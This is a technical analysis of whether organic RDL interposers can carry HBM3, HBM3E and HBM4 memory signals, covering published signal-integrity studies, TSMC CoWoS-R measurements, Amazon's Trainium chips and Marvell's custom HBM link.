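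### Simulations of HBM3 at 2 and 4 micrometres

Engineers usually judge a link by its eye diagram, which overlays the waveforms of many successive bits on a single plot. If the ones and zeros stay apart, an open area shaped like an eye appears in the middle. Noise reduces the eye's height, and timing errors, or jitter, reduce its width. A standard may define an area in the middle of the plot that no waveform may enter, and may also limit the highest and lowest voltage.

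*Signal Integrity of 2-μm-Pitch RDL Interposer for High-Performance Signal Processing* used such diagrams to compare RDL interposers at pitches of 2 and 4 micrometres. Kudo, Tanaka and colleagues presented it in 2023 at ECTC, a major packaging conference. They work for Dai Nippon Printing, a Japanese company that was developing the 2-micrometre version. They simulated HBM3 at 6.4 Gb/s over wires 7.1 millimetres long, with 1.3 millimetres under each chip and 4.5 millimetres between the two.

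The engineers allowed only two signal layers, to limit cost and warpage, and tried three layouts:

| Layout | Line/space | Shielding within the layer | Result for HBM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shielded | 1/1 µm | A ground trace on both sides of each signal | Passed with the least crosstalk and jitter |
| Partly shielded | 1/1 µm | One ground trace for two signals | Passed |
| Unshielded | 2/2 µm | None, only a ground layer underneath | Exceeded the voltage limits |

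In the unshielded layout, the gaps were 2 micrometres under the chips and 5.8 micrometres in the open area between them. The eye stayed open and no waveform entered the keep-out area, but the link failed. Without ground traces, crosstalk pushed the voltage above and below the permitted range of 0 to 0.4 volts.

The two-layer limit ruled out shielding at the coarser, 4-micrometre pitch because pads under the chips block part of each layer. Kudo and colleagues used pads 10 micrometres wide with their centres 73 micrometres apart, which leaves gaps of 63 micrometres. With two signal layers, each layer has to carry 12 signals through every gap. Twelve traces at 2/2 µm fit, since they need 50 micrometres including the spaces at both ends, but adding a ground trace on both sides of each signal would raise that to 102. Six shielded signals per layer need 54 micrometres, so shielding at this pitch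 takes four signal layers, as Kudo and colleagues also concluded.

That is one more than the formula gave for HBM3 on a 6-millimetre edge. The formula describes the open area, and the wiring is tighter among the pads at both ends. If HBM4 sent twice as many signals through the same gaps, it would need four layers unshielded and seven with full shielding. A different pad arrangement would change those numbers, but the layer counts in the earlier table are best read as minimums.

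The finer lines in this study also avoided the usual increase in resistance. Kudo and colleagues made them 3 micrometres tall and 1 micrometre wide, which gave them three-quarters of the copper cross-section of the 2/2 µm lines, which were 2 micrometres tall. Taller copper makes a fine pitch more useful, but tall, narrow traces are harder to make. The company used plasma etching to remove the seed layer without eating into them.

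Dai Nippon Printing has a commercial interest in showing that a 4-micrometre pitch falls short, but SPIL, which offers packages at that pitch (2/2 µm), found much the same problem. Shih and colleagues simulated links about 4 millimetres long and required an eye at least 0.7 of a bit wide. With unshielded traces at 2/2 µm, crosstalk was too high for HBM2 and HBM3. The link passed when they put a ground trace beside each signal, and apparently also when they kept the traces at 2 micrometres and widened the gaps to 4. The wider gaps give a 6-micrometre pitch, at which two layers across 6 millimetres hold 2,000 wires, so HBM3 still fits without ground traces. SPIL recommends the design with ground traces, using five layers.

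*HBM3 Modules on Latest High Density Organic Laminate* (2023), by IBM engineers, reports that a link between chips on a laminate met the HBM3 timing requirements with some margin. Laminate is the type of board used for package substrates, and this one had unusually fine traces and gaps, both 1.5 micrometres wide. The analysis covered the whole link and included misalignment between layers and variations in insulator thickness, both of which are harder to control in a laminate than on a wafer.

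*Electrical design challenges in High Bandwidth Memory and Advanced Interface Bus interfaces* (Mihai and Li, 2021), from Singapore's public research agency A*STAR, uses simulation and electrical measurement to study fan-out wiring for HBM. It covers traces 2 micrometres wide and thick with 2-micrometre gaps, and a version with all three dimensions at 1 micrometre. A*STAR's *Design and development of high density fan out wafer level package* describes a package that joins four small accelerator chips in a ring, with five metal layers and a minimum line width and spacing of 2 micrometres. The chips communicate through the Advanced Interface Bus, another wide and relatively slow interface, so the package is evidence that the wiring can be built, but not that HBM runs on it.

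### Measured speed on CoWoS-R

Measurements on TSMC's own polymer wiring are more encouraging than the unshielded simulations. Yang and colleagues describe an HBM3 link on CoWoS-R, designed for 9.2 Gb/s per pin, in which ground traces alternate with signal traces. They give their figures at 4.6 gigahertz, the frequency of a string of alternating ones and zeros at that rate. The loss was 0.38 decibels per millimetre, so about 77% of the voltage would arrive after 6 millimetres, roughly the length that SPIL gives for HBM3. The crosstalk at the transmitting end was 37.6 decibels below the signal, or 1.3% of its voltage.

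Yang and colleagues tested the design with two chips and simulated the highest rate:

| Data rate per pin | Evidence | Width of the eye, as a share of one bit | Width in picoseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 Gb/s | Measured, 7 nm test chip | more than 0.56 | more than 78 |
| 8.6 Gb/s | Measured, 3 nm test chip | 0.48 | 56 |
| 9.2 Gb/s | Simulated | 0.595 | 65 |

The simulated eye at 9.2 Gb/s is wider than the measured eye at 8.6 Gb/s, although a faster link should have less time to spare. The simulation probably leaves out some imperfections of a real chip, so 8.6 Gb/s is the safer figure. It is well above HBM3's standard 6.4 Gb/s and slightly above HBM4's 8 Gb/s.

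These tests exceed the limit Patel reported in 2022, when plain CoWoS-R could not carry HBM3 at full speed. An earlier CoWoS-R test chip from GUC, a Taiwanese chip-design company, used HBM2E at only 4 Gb/s, according to a company announcement in Digitimes.

HBM4 will be harder to wire than the 8.6 Gb/s result suggests, because it has to fit twice as many wires into the same length of edge. Keeping the HBM3 shielding pattern would therefore take about twice as many signal layers. Removing the ground traces saves layers but adds the crosstalk that Kudo and colleagues and SPIL found. HPCwire's *GUC Taped Out 3nm 8.6Gbps HBM3 and 5Tbps/mm GLink-2.5D IP* puts the gain from unshielded wiring at a factor of two, in line with the formula. GUC gets that gain in its own links between processors because it designed the circuits at both ends to tolerate crosstalk, whereas in an HBM link the memory maker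 supplies the circuits at one end.

Silicon interposers have similar trouble at these speeds. Signal Integrity Journal's *Innovative Interposer Solutions for HBM3/4* summarises a 2025 study in which conventional silicon layouts performed poorly above 7.2 Gb/s, mainly because crosstalk caused jitter. A new shielding structure raised the limit to 9.8 Gb/s. Reaching 12.8 Gb/s also required equalisation, in which circuits in the receiver correct for distortion in the wires. At EPEPS 2024, a conference on the electrical performance of packages, a group from the South Korean university KAIST and the memory maker SK hynix presented another shielding scheme for silicon, which needs fewer metal layers and reached 7.1 Gb/s with wiring denser than HBM3's. CoWoS-R's measured 8.6 Gb/s compares well with these results, although the designs and tests differ too much for a ranking.

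Noise in the power supply also uses up part of the timing margin. Shih and colleagues estimate that capacitors at two positions in a fan-out package reduce this noise by about 15%, and that adding capacitors at a third position, nearer the chips, brings the reduction to 30%. The capacitors may let a designer run the existing wires faster, but they do not make room for more wires.

Coarser pitch can reduce speed even when the number of wires stays the same. Besides HBM, Kudo and colleagues simulated UCIe, an open standard for links between chips, over 2.4 millimetres. All the layouts fitted in two signal layers. The unshielded layout, with traces 2 micrometres wide and gaps of 3.5, worked at up to 16 Gb/s, while both shielded layouts, with 1/1 µm lines, reached 32 Gb/s, so the coarser lines halved the bandwidth available in two layers.

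### When coarse wiring would cost channels

If the packager cannot add enough layers, some memory channels may not fit. The next table assumes HBM4 with 3,400 signals on an 8-millimetre edge. The last column gives the number of channels that would fit with only three signal layers, about what a six-layer interposer allows, and no ground traces, assuming the signals are divided equally among the 32 channels.

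| Line/space | Signal wires per mm per layer, no ground traces | Signal layers for all of HBM4, unshielded | The same with a ground trace beside each signal | Channels that fit in three unshielded layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/2 µm | 250 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 4/4 µm | 125 | 4 | 7 | 28 |
| 5/5 µm | 100 | 5 | 9 | 22 |
| 10/10 µm | 50 | 9 | 17 | 11 |

At HBM4's standard rate, 22 channels at 5/5 µm would provide 1,408 gigabytes per second, 69% of the full bandwidth, and 11 channels at 10/10 µm would provide 704 gigabytes per second. The stack's usable capacity would fall in the same proportion as its bandwidth, because each channel connects to its own part of the memory.

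Yu compares the wafer-sized InFO, which has 5/5 µm lines, with a module whose chips sit directly on a package substrate with 10/10 µm lines. The substrate has half the line density, as the formula predicts.

Coarse wiring needs even more layers because the traces have to pass between pads. In Kudo and colleagues' HBM3 layout, a total of 24 signals have to pass through each 63-micrometre gap. Only five traces fit in that gap at 5/5 µm, so the interface needs five signal layers even without shielding. At 10/10 µm, only two traces fit, so it needs twelve. Coarser processes usually also have larger pads, which narrow the gaps further.

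Wider gaps reduce crosstalk, so a 5/5 µm design may need fewer ground traces than one at 2/2 µm. Older memory is also easier to route. Zoschke and colleagues laid out about 1,700 signals for HBM2E in four polymer layers at 4/4 µm, on top of a silicon interposer. If signals and grounds alternate, as in one of their two arrangements, those layers hold 250 signals per millimetre, and the interface needs 6.8 millimetres of edge, which fits within the 10-millimetre width of an HBM2E stack.

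The Fraunhofer team then built test wafers with three such layers and lines up to 6 millimetres long. In 9,840 tests for each type of structure on a wafer, they found no short circuits between neighbouring lines, and only a few lines had unexpected resistance. For HBM3, the team plans to move to 3/3 µm.

A packager limited to about 4/4 µm could therefore still connect a complete HBM2E stack, at 410 gigabytes per second. With HBM4, it would have to add layers or leave some channels out. If it could fit all the HBM4 wires but had to run them at 6.4 Gb/s, the stack would still deliver 1,638 gigabytes per second and its full capacity, both more than with 22 channels at 8 Gb/s.

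## Amazon's Trainium2 and Trainium3: fast memory on an organic interposer

Amazon's chip-design unit, Annapurna Labs, develops the Trainium AI accelerators for AWS, the company's cloud business. TSMC makes the chips and packages the two latest generations, Trainium2 and Trainium3, on CoWoS-R. Trainium3 runs its HBM3E at 9.6 Gb/s per pin, which is faster than the 8.6 Gb/s that Yang and colleagues measured on a CoWoS-R test chip and close to the 9.8 Gb/s maximum for HBM3E.

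AWS publishes the memory figures, but the packaging details come mostly from the research firm SemiAnalysis, mainly its article *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025). SemiAnalysis's *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) listed Trainium2's packaging as "CoWoS-S / R", which could mean a silicon or polymer interposer. The 2025 article identifies the interposer as polymer in both generations. A comparison table in 3DTested's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra* lists both chips' packaging only as "CoWoS-?", so the evidence for polymer comes largely from SemiAnalysis.

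### Two interposers on one substrate

Each package holds two compute dies and four HBM3E stacks. Each compute die shares an interposer with the two stacks next to it, and both interposers sit on one package substrate. According to Patel and colleagues, each interposer is about the size of a reticle, roughly 830 square millimetres, and has six layers of copper in polymer. Trainium2 also has two blank silicon dies for structural support.

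The memory wires run only between a compute die and its neighbouring stacks, so they don't cross the coarser substrate. The two compute dies communicate through the substrate, apparently over extra-short-reach links, which use relatively few wires at high speed. The substrate has twenty build-up layers, which hold some of the wiring that a single large interposer could have carried.

By the earlier count, an HBM3 interface with a ground trace beside every signal needs three layers at a 4-micrometre pitch. HBM3E has the same number of wires, so six layers would leave three for ground and power. Amazon's layout may differ, but the company did not need unusually fine lines to connect the whole interface.

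### Bandwidth and data rate

AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) gives Trainium3 144 gigabytes of HBM3E and 4.9 terabytes per second of bandwidth, 1.7 times as much as Trainium2. These figures match the data rates that Patel and colleagues report:

Trainium2: 4 stacks × 1,024 wires × 5.7 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 2,918 gigabytes per second

Trainium3: 4 stacks × 1,024 wires × 9.6 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 4,915 gigabytes per second

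Trainium3's 144-gigabyte capacity suggests that it has four memory stacks, since a stack of twelve 24-gigabit dies holds 36 gigabytes. Some published tables list eight stacks, but each would then have to hold 18 gigabytes. Eight stacks would also halve the data rate to 4.8 Gb/s, which would make the chip much weaker evidence for organic interposers.

The bandwidth also shows that Amazon connected every memory channel. If only 15 of the 16 channels in each stack were connected, the remaining wires would have to run at 10.2 Gb/s, above the HBM3E maximum, to reach the same total.

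In December 2025, Patel and colleagues called 9.6 Gb/s the highest HBM3E speed they had seen. They blamed Trainium2's much lower speed on Samsung, whose HBM3E they considered clearly worse than that of SK hynix and Micron, the suppliers for Trainium3. The 2024 article instead attributes the lower speed to AWS, which was fitting some Trainium2 chips with HBM3 and others with HBM3E and used firmware to hold them all to the same HBM3 speed. AWS might later have offered an HBM3E version at 3.2 terabytes per second, but even that is only 6.25 Gb/s per pin. Both explanations can be true, since slow HBM3E would have left AWS little to gain from a separate fast version.

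Neither explanation involves the interposer, so the improvement from Trainium2 to Trainium3 is weak evidence of how polymer compares with silicon. Amazon also moved the compute dies from a 5-nanometre to a 3-nanometre process, which may have improved the circuits that drive the memory wires. But Patel and colleagues report that the two packages have exactly the same layout. CoWoS-R therefore probably did not limit Trainium2 to 5.7 Gb/s, unless the designers rearranged the wiring inside the interposer for Trainium3.

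Programs can use the bandwidth in practice. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) ran small test programs on Trainium3 and found that it reached its peak use of memory bandwidth even with small transfers. They say Nvidia's processors cannot do this, and they credit the circuits that generate Trainium's memory requests. The result shows that the memory link keeps up when those circuits push it to its limit, though the interposer is not the reason small transfers perform so well. Amazon's engineers helped SemiAnalysis validate the tests.

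### Comparison with Nvidia's B300

The closest Nvidia chip of the same period is the B300, also called Blackwell Ultra. It uses CoWoS-L, which TechSearch International (2025) lists as the packaging for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Its memory is very similar to Trainium3's. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* examines a 36-gigabyte stack of twelve 24-gigabit dies from Micron, one of Amazon's two suppliers. Nvidia rates the whole chip at 8 terabytes per second, and the other B300 speeds in the table are calculated from that figure.

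| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Two CoWoS-R interposers | Two CoWoS-R interposers | CoWoS-L, with silicon bridges |
| HBM3E stacks | 4 of 24 GB | 4 of 36 GB | 8 of 36 GB |
| Data rate per pin | 5.7 Gb/s | 9.6 Gb/s | 7.8 Gb/s |
| Bandwidth per stack | 730 GB/s | 1,229 GB/s | 1,000 GB/s |
| Total bandwidth | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

Each of Trainium3's memory stacks delivers 23% more bandwidth than one of Nvidia's, so Amazon's organic interposer carries memory signals faster than Nvidia's silicon bridges have to. This rules out a large speed penalty for the organic interposer, but it doesn't show that polymer carries signals better than silicon bridges, because Nvidia may have chosen a cautious speed to suit the memory available earlier or to save power. Nvidia rated the B200, which started shipping at the end of 2024, at 8 terabytes per second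 and kept that figure for the B300.

Trainium3 has only 61% of the B300's total memory bandwidth. Reading all the weights of a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes about 14 milliseconds on Trainium3 and 9 on the B300. This limits output for a single user to about 70 tokens per second on Trainium3 and 114 on the B300, compared with about 42 on Trainium2.

Trainium3 still has far more memory bandwidth per operation than the B300 because, going by the figures in 3DTested, it performs only about a sixth as much 4-bit arithmetic. Trainium2 also had a lot of bandwidth for its arithmetic. The 2024 SemiAnalysis article puts it at about 226 operations of 16-bit arithmetic per byte of memory bandwidth, lower than the 300 to 560 that Nvidia's H100 and GB200 and Google's TPUv6e were designed for. A chip whose interposer limited its memory bandwidth would be unlikely to have such a low ratio.

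### What Amazon chose

Trainium3 has less total bandwidth than the B300 because it has four memory stacks instead of eight. The organic interposer did not impose that limit, since TSMC later fitted eight stacks on a single CoWoS-R interposer in its cooling experiment.

Amazon could have put the whole package on silicon. Its two interposers, each the size of one reticle, together cover about 1,660 square millimetres, and TSMC makes silicon interposers up to about 2,700. Patel and colleagues say that the organic interposer costs much less and tolerates mechanical strain better, and they describe Amazon as pressing its suppliers hard on price.

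Using two small interposers instead of one large one probably saves money as well. If defects fall at random and a one-reticle interposer has a 90% chance of having none, one twice as large has a chance of about 81%. A bonding fault also ruins fewer parts, because each interposer carries one compute die and two memory stacks instead of two dies and four stacks. Each module is also shorter, so it bows less.

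The drawback is slower access to half of the memory. When a compute die needs data from a stack on the other interposer, the request must pass through the substrate and the other compute die. Patel and colleagues called the penalty slight in 2024 and compared it with the one in AMD's MI300X, which uses a silicon interposer. Programmers can avoid much of the penalty by keeping data close to the cores that use it.

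Trainium3 has eight processor cores, and at launch AWS's software could group them at most in pairs. Each pair appears to the programmer as a separate device with 36 gigabytes of memory, the capacity of one stack. Expert programmers like this arrangement because it lets them control every movement of data between cores. Most researchers would rather treat the package as one device with 144 gigabytes, but AWS first had to write a compiler that could do this without too much traffic between the cores. A single large interposer would not have removed that problem entirely, because the chip would still have had eight separate cores.

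Amazon makes up for its smaller packages by using more of them. Its largest Trainium3 server joins 144 chips across two racks, with a total memory bandwidth of about 706 terabytes per second. Nvidia's rack of 72 B300s has 576. An inspector who counted packages without looking at their memory would therefore overstate Amazon's capacity relative to Nvidia's.

Apart from the effects of these choices, the interposer itself has few visible drawbacks. Every channel works, and the data rate is 98% of the HBM3E maximum. The interposer may still have worse yield than silicon, or the memory link may use more power. Measuring either difference would require building the same chip on both kinds of interposer.

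### Silicon parts and design skill

The interposers still contain silicon, in the form of integrated passive devices. Patel and colleagues report thousands of these in each interposer, placed under the parts of the chip that draw current most abruptly, such as the memory interface. That number is surprisingly high, because 2,000 devices in a reticle-sized interposer would average at most about 0.4 square millimetres each, even if they covered its entire area. Either the devices are tiny or the count refers to individual capacitors within larger pieces.

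Patel and colleagues also credit these devices with "sub-micron wiring density", which capacitors alone would not provide. TSMC's CoWoS-R+ included a silicon block for fine connections, and Amazon's interposer might contain something similar. If some of the memory wires pass through silicon, the interposer is not fully organic, and Trainium3's 9.6 Gb/s is weaker evidence for polymer wiring. However, Patel and colleagues describe the six copper layers as the interposer's wiring, and Yang and colleagues' measurements make speeds near this level plausible for polymer alone. The safest conclusion is that HBM3E can run at nearly full speed on an organic interposer with many silicon capacitors, and would probably run slower without them.

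A packager would also need a good design. Marvell, an American company that designs chips for other firms, developed Trainium2 with Amazon. According to Patel and colleagues, Marvell had trouble designing the RDL interposer, and the Taiwanese design company Alchip had to help produce a workable version. The project took far too long, and Amazon assigned the physical design of Trainium3, including the package, to Alchip.

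Patel and colleagues do not say what went wrong, so the difficulty could have been in the memory wiring, the power supply or the mechanical design. But Marvell is an experienced company, and it struggled even with TSMC available to manufacture its design. A group packaging chips in secret could buy the lithography and plating tools and still fail at this stage. It is unclear how long this would delay such a group. Alchip solved the problem, and Amazon kept the same package layout for the next generation, so someone who obtained a finished design for a particular chip and memory stack could skip much of the work.

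### Production in 2026

In 2024, Patel and colleagues reported that AWS was installing a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Each package has two interposers and four HBM stacks, so the cluster needed 800,000 organic interposers and 1.6 million HBM stacks. Chen and Patel (2026) report in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that Anthropic now uses both Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve its models and to generate trial runs for reinforcement learning.

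AWS opened Trainium3 to customers in December 2025, and production increased greatly in 2026. *AWS Trainium 3 ramp set to boost Taiwan suppliers* (Lee, 2026) reported in June that Trainium3 servers were entering volume production and that shipments could keep growing into early 2027. Two weeks later, suppliers said AWS had told them it would raise third-quarter shipments, by an estimated 20 to 30% over the original plan (DIGITIMES, *（獨家）AWS上修ASIC伺服器出貨量 台系供應鏈驚喜*, 2026).

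The number of chips this represents is harder to estimate. Schultz writes in *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies* that Amazon's custom chip business has passed $25 billion in annualized revenue, but that figure includes Graviton server processors, which are not AI accelerators. A percentage increase over an unpublished plan can't be converted into a number of chips either. The Trainium2 cluster is therefore the firmest basis for an estimate, which comes to close to a million organic interposers under AI chips before large-scale Trainium3 production began.

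So far, most of these chips have gone into AWS's own data centres, where an inspector would know whom to ask about them. That is due to change in 2027, when Amazon plans to start selling Trainium3 to outside customers, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026).

### Trainium4

Amazon's next chip, Trainium4, will be harder to build on an organic interposer. In December 2026, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said that it would have five times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory capacity of Trainium3, and that servers would start reaching production in the second half of 2027 (Haranas, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, 2026). That comes to about 24.5 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 288 gigabytes of memory.

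Patel and colleagues expected eight stacks of HBM4, which matches the capacity if each holds 36 gigabytes. Each stack would then need to deliver about 3.1 terabytes per second, or 12 Gb/s on each of its 2,048 data wires. A year earlier the target was four times Trainium3's bandwidth, which would have needed only 9.6 Gb/s per wire, the speed Trainium3 already reaches.

Garman's figures do not show which interposer Amazon will use. Standard HBM4 at 12 Gb/s would have to run 25% faster than Trainium3's memory, with twice as many wires in about the same length of processor edge. Amazon could add layers to CoWoS-R or switch to CoWoS-L, which has silicon bridges. Choosing CoWoS-L would suggest that organic wiring had become too costly or too slow for the newest memory, though Amazon might also have other reasons, such as a denser connection between the compute dies.

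Trainium4 could also change the memory interface. In August 2026, Nvidia announced NVHBM, a custom memory design that moves the memory controller from the processor into the base die of the memory stack, and named Annapurna Labs as the first company to work on it. The headline of StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack* puts Trainium4 first in line for NVHBM, but Nvidia's announcement links Trainium4 only to NVLink Fusion, a technology for connecting other companies' chips to Nvidia's systems. TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* notes that Amazon has not specified which chip will use NVHBM.

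The choice would affect the interposer because NVHBM has a narrower interface than standard HBM, and Nvidia says this makes the interposer easier to route.

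## Marvell's HBM4-class link on nine organic layers

Marvell, which designed Trainium2 with Amazon, has designed a link to carry 4.1 terabytes per second from a single memory stack over polymer wiring. The link has 1,024 data wires, half as many as standard HBM4, and runs each at 32 Gb/s, but it needs a memory stack with a custom base die. No company appears to have shipped an accelerator that connects standard HBM4 through a purely organic interposer.

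### Why HBM4 is harder to wire than HBM3E

HBM4's extra data wires need about twice as many signal layers along the same processor edge. In *Redefining XPU Memory For AI Data Centers Through Custom HBM4*, Alphawave Semi, which designs memory interfaces, calls this denser wiring the main challenge.

Power delivery also takes up routing space. Intel explained at ECTC 2026 that HBM4's interface circuits need additional supply voltages (Ahmad et al.). The copper for these supplies displaces some signal traces and crowds the rest closer together. In designing a silicon bridge for HBM4E, the faster successor to HBM4, Intel eased the crowding by treating each layer differently. It put the longest wires on a layer where only about 28% of their length ran through the tightest area, and shorter wires on a lower layer where the share was about 84%. A designer could do the same with polymer layers.

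The wires also have to run much faster than engineers first expected. In June 2024, Design & Reuse's *Alphawave Semi Elevates AI with Cutting-Edge HBM4 Technology* (2024) still gave HBM4 a rate of 6 Gb/s per pin, well below the fastest HBM3. JEDEC settled on 8 Gb/s. Nvidia then raised its requirement for the Rubin platform to more than 11 Gb/s, according to TrendForce research summarised by I-Connect007. In June 2026, SK hynix previewed an HBM4E stack with a bandwidth of about 4 terabytes per second (Mujtaba, *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*, 2026), which requires 15.6 Gb/s per pin over 2,048 wires. A bit lasts 167 picoseconds at 6 Gb/s but only 64 at 15.6 Gb/s, so the same crosstalk and supply noise do much more harm.

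TSMC responded by using more layers than the six in earlier CoWoS-R. In May 2024, a TSMC director said that both CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L used more than eight layers to route HBM4's 2,000-plus connections (Shilov, 2024, *TSMC Readies Next-Gen HBM4 Base Dies, Built on 12nm and 5nm Nodes*).

### Samsung's eight layers of silicon

Silicon interposers also need more layers for the new memory. Samsung estimated at ECTC 2026 that an interposer for HBM4E could require twice as many layers as one for HBM3E and five times as many as one for HBM2. It then proposed an eight-layer silicon interposer for HBM4E at up to 12 Gb/s, with 20% fewer layers than it had estimated. These figures imply ten layers for HBM4E in the original estimate, five for HBM3E and two for HBM2.

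Samsung's layout uses six of its eight layers for signals, repeating a pattern of two signal layers and one ground layer, and staggers the traces to reduce crosstalk. If the 3,400 signals assumed earlier were spread evenly over six layers and 8 millimetres of edge, each would have an average width of 14 micrometres. A 2/2 µm signal trace with a ground trace beside it takes up 8 micrometres. By this estimate, polymer lines would be fine enough for Samsung's layout in the open area between the chips. The wiring is tighter among the pads under the chips, where silicon's finer lines would help more.

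Organic designs seem to need about one more layer than silicon, a modest penalty. Trainium3 uses six layers for HBM3E, where Samsung's ratio implies five, and Marvell's link uses nine. The comparison is rough because these designs run at different speeds.

Silicon has a clearer advantage in power delivery. Samsung expects HBM4E to use 86% more power than HBM3E, and it builds dense capacitors into the interposer's first metal layer to steady the supply. Signals also use that layer, so Samsung moved some wiring elsewhere to spread the capacitors evenly between the processor and memory sides. An RDL designer has to find room to mount separate silicon capacitors, as Amazon did.

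### How Marvell's link works

Normally, the processor contains the memory controller, which schedules reads and writes, and the circuits that drive the wide interface to the stack. Marvell keeps the usual DRAM dies but puts them on a base die of its own design. The controller can move into this die, and a narrower, faster link then connects the die to the processor. The bandwidth is the same as that of a standard interface running at 16 Gb/s:

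Marvell's link: 1,024 wires × 32 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 4,096 gigabytes per second

Standard interface: 2,048 wires × 16 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 4,096 gigabytes per second

Each of the 1,024 "channels" in Marvell's description is a single wire. If they were 64-bit memory channels, the link would deliver 262 terabytes per second. The narrower link still gives access to all the memory, because a controller in the base die can reach all the DRAM above it, whereas leaving HBM channels unconnected would cut off some of the DRAM.

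The link suits polymer wiring mainly because Marvell shortens the wires from 6.5 millimetres to 1.5. JEDEC fixes the pad positions on a standard stack, which forces designers to use long routes, but a custom base die can presumably have its pads close to the edge facing the processor.

The table gives an estimate of how much this helps, based on the loss of 0.38 decibels per millimetre at 4.6 gigahertz that Yang and colleagues reported for CoWoS-R. The relevant frequency is half the data rate, or 16 gigahertz for Marvell's link and 8 gigahertz for the standard interface at 16 Gb/s. The estimate scales the loss in proportion to frequency, which is probably somewhat pessimistic.

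| | Data rate per pin | Length | Estimated loss | Voltage that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marvell's link | 32 Gb/s | 1.5 mm | 2.0 dB | 80% |
| Standard interface | 16 Gb/s | 6.5 mm | 4.3 dB | 61% |
| Marvell's rate at the standard length | 32 Gb/s | 6.5 mm | 8.6 dB | 37% |

Marvell's signal arrives stronger than the standard one even though it changes twice as fast. Timing tolerances are tighter, because each bit lasts only 31 picoseconds. Over the standard distance, polymer wiring at 32 Gb/s would lose nearly two-thirds of the voltage, so Marvell had to move the pads to narrow the interface this way.

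Marvell's link probably occupies a much shorter edge, which would help explain why it uses nine layers at 2/2 µm for 1,024 data wires. If the edge were 61% shorter, as in the similar link that Yogananda and Li simulated, it would be about 3.1 millimetres long. With a ground trace beside each signal, the data wires would fill three signal layers. Three ground layers and one power layer would bring the total to seven, before counting clocks and commands. Ahmad and colleagues say Marvell varies the shielding and routing pattern between sections of the link to maximise bandwidth while controlling crosstalk.

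Marvell's interposer has the same nine layers and line/space as the standard-interface version in its comparison, so it is no simpler. Marvell used the shorter distance to increase bandwidth. This suggests that nine polymer layers can also hold standard HBM4 wiring, although the wires would have to run more slowly.

Marvell presented the design as a routing and signal-integrity analysis, and Ahmad and colleagues report no measurements from a working link. They also don't specify whether each wire carries data in both directions. Standard HBM data wires do, so all of them can carry data to the processor during a read. If some of Marvell's 1,024 wires only carry data to the memory, a processor reading a model's weights would get less than 4.1 terabytes per second.

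Marvell says the link also cuts the processor area devoted to HBM by about 60%. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's Rubin devotes about 16% of its die to HBM, so the same reduction would free nearly a tenth of the die.

The effect on power is less certain. Marvell promises 70% less power in the memory interface with its *Custom HBM Compute Architecture*, but the narrow link that Yogananda and Li simulated used more energy per useful bit than standard HBM4. Marvell's much shorter wires should help, but only measurements on a finished chip can show whether the link saves power.

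### The interposer Marvell already sells

Marvell also has an organic interposer in production for older memory. In May 2025, Marvell (2025) announced a package with 1,390 square millimetres of silicon, four stacks of HBM3 or HBM3E, and six redistribution layers. A large cloud company had qualified it, and production was increasing. Marvell was still qualifying the technology for HBM4.

Marvell calls the interposer modular because each compute die gets a separate one, cut to fit it, with high-bandwidth connections between the dies. This uses less material than a single interposer under the whole group of chips. It also lets the manufacturer replace an individual die, so a fault wastes less. Marvell advertises packages 2.8 times larger than the largest single chip a scanner can print, which measures 26 by 33 millimetres. The 1,390 square millimetres of silicon are about 1.6 times that area,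 so the 2.8 figure probably includes the memory stacks or some other part of the package.

The product Marvell describes closely resembles Trainium2, which also has six redistribution layers, four HBM stacks and a separate interposer for each compute die. Marvell did not name its customer, but the two may well be the same product. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that a second accelerator uses this kind of interposer.

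Marvell appears to want suppliers besides TSMC. It promotes the platform as a way to avoid long waits for packaging. Its press release quotes executives from the packaging contractors ASE, Amkor and SPIL but does not identify which of them, if any, builds the interposer. Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which supplied custom silicon capacitors for the power supply, also contributed a statement.

### How fast standard HBM4 can run on polymer

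The study that found silicon layouts needed equalisation to reach 12.8 Gb/s came from DesignCon 2025, an electronics design conference. Its engineers also assessed whether RDL interposers were feasible for HBM3 and HBM4, but the summary in Signal Integrity Journal gives no separate speed for RDL interposers.

The engineers used two- and three-dimensional electromagnetic simulations to calculate signal loss and crosstalk. They then separated the timing errors into those caused by earlier bits, by neighbouring wires and by slow voltage changes, and drew up a budget for the whole link at 12.8 Gb/s. For equalisation, a filter boosts the high frequencies weakened by the wire, and a circuit subtracts what remains of the previous one or two bits. Signal Integrity Journal mentions "experimental validation" without describing what the engineers measured. The study supports 12.8 Gb/s as a design target,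 not as a measured speed for HBM4 on polymer.

When the processor writes data, the equalisation circuits have to be in the memory stack, so a packager with poor wiring can't add them.

In April 2025, GUC (2025) announced that it had sent TSMC a test chip with a standard HBM4 interface, to be manufactured and packaged with CoWoS-R. Based on its design checks, GUC expected the interface to work at 12 Gb/s over the full range of operating conditions. A year later, GUC (2026) demonstrated a 12 Gb/s interface connected to a partner's HBM4 memory. It reported using CoWoS but did not identify the type, so the working link may have run over silicon.

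| Design | Data wires per stack | Interposer | Data rate per pin | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium3 | 1,024, HBM3E | 6 organic layers | 9.6 Gb/s | Shipping |
| GUC test chip, 2025 | 2,048, HBM4 | CoWoS-R | 12 Gb/s | Design sent for manufacture |
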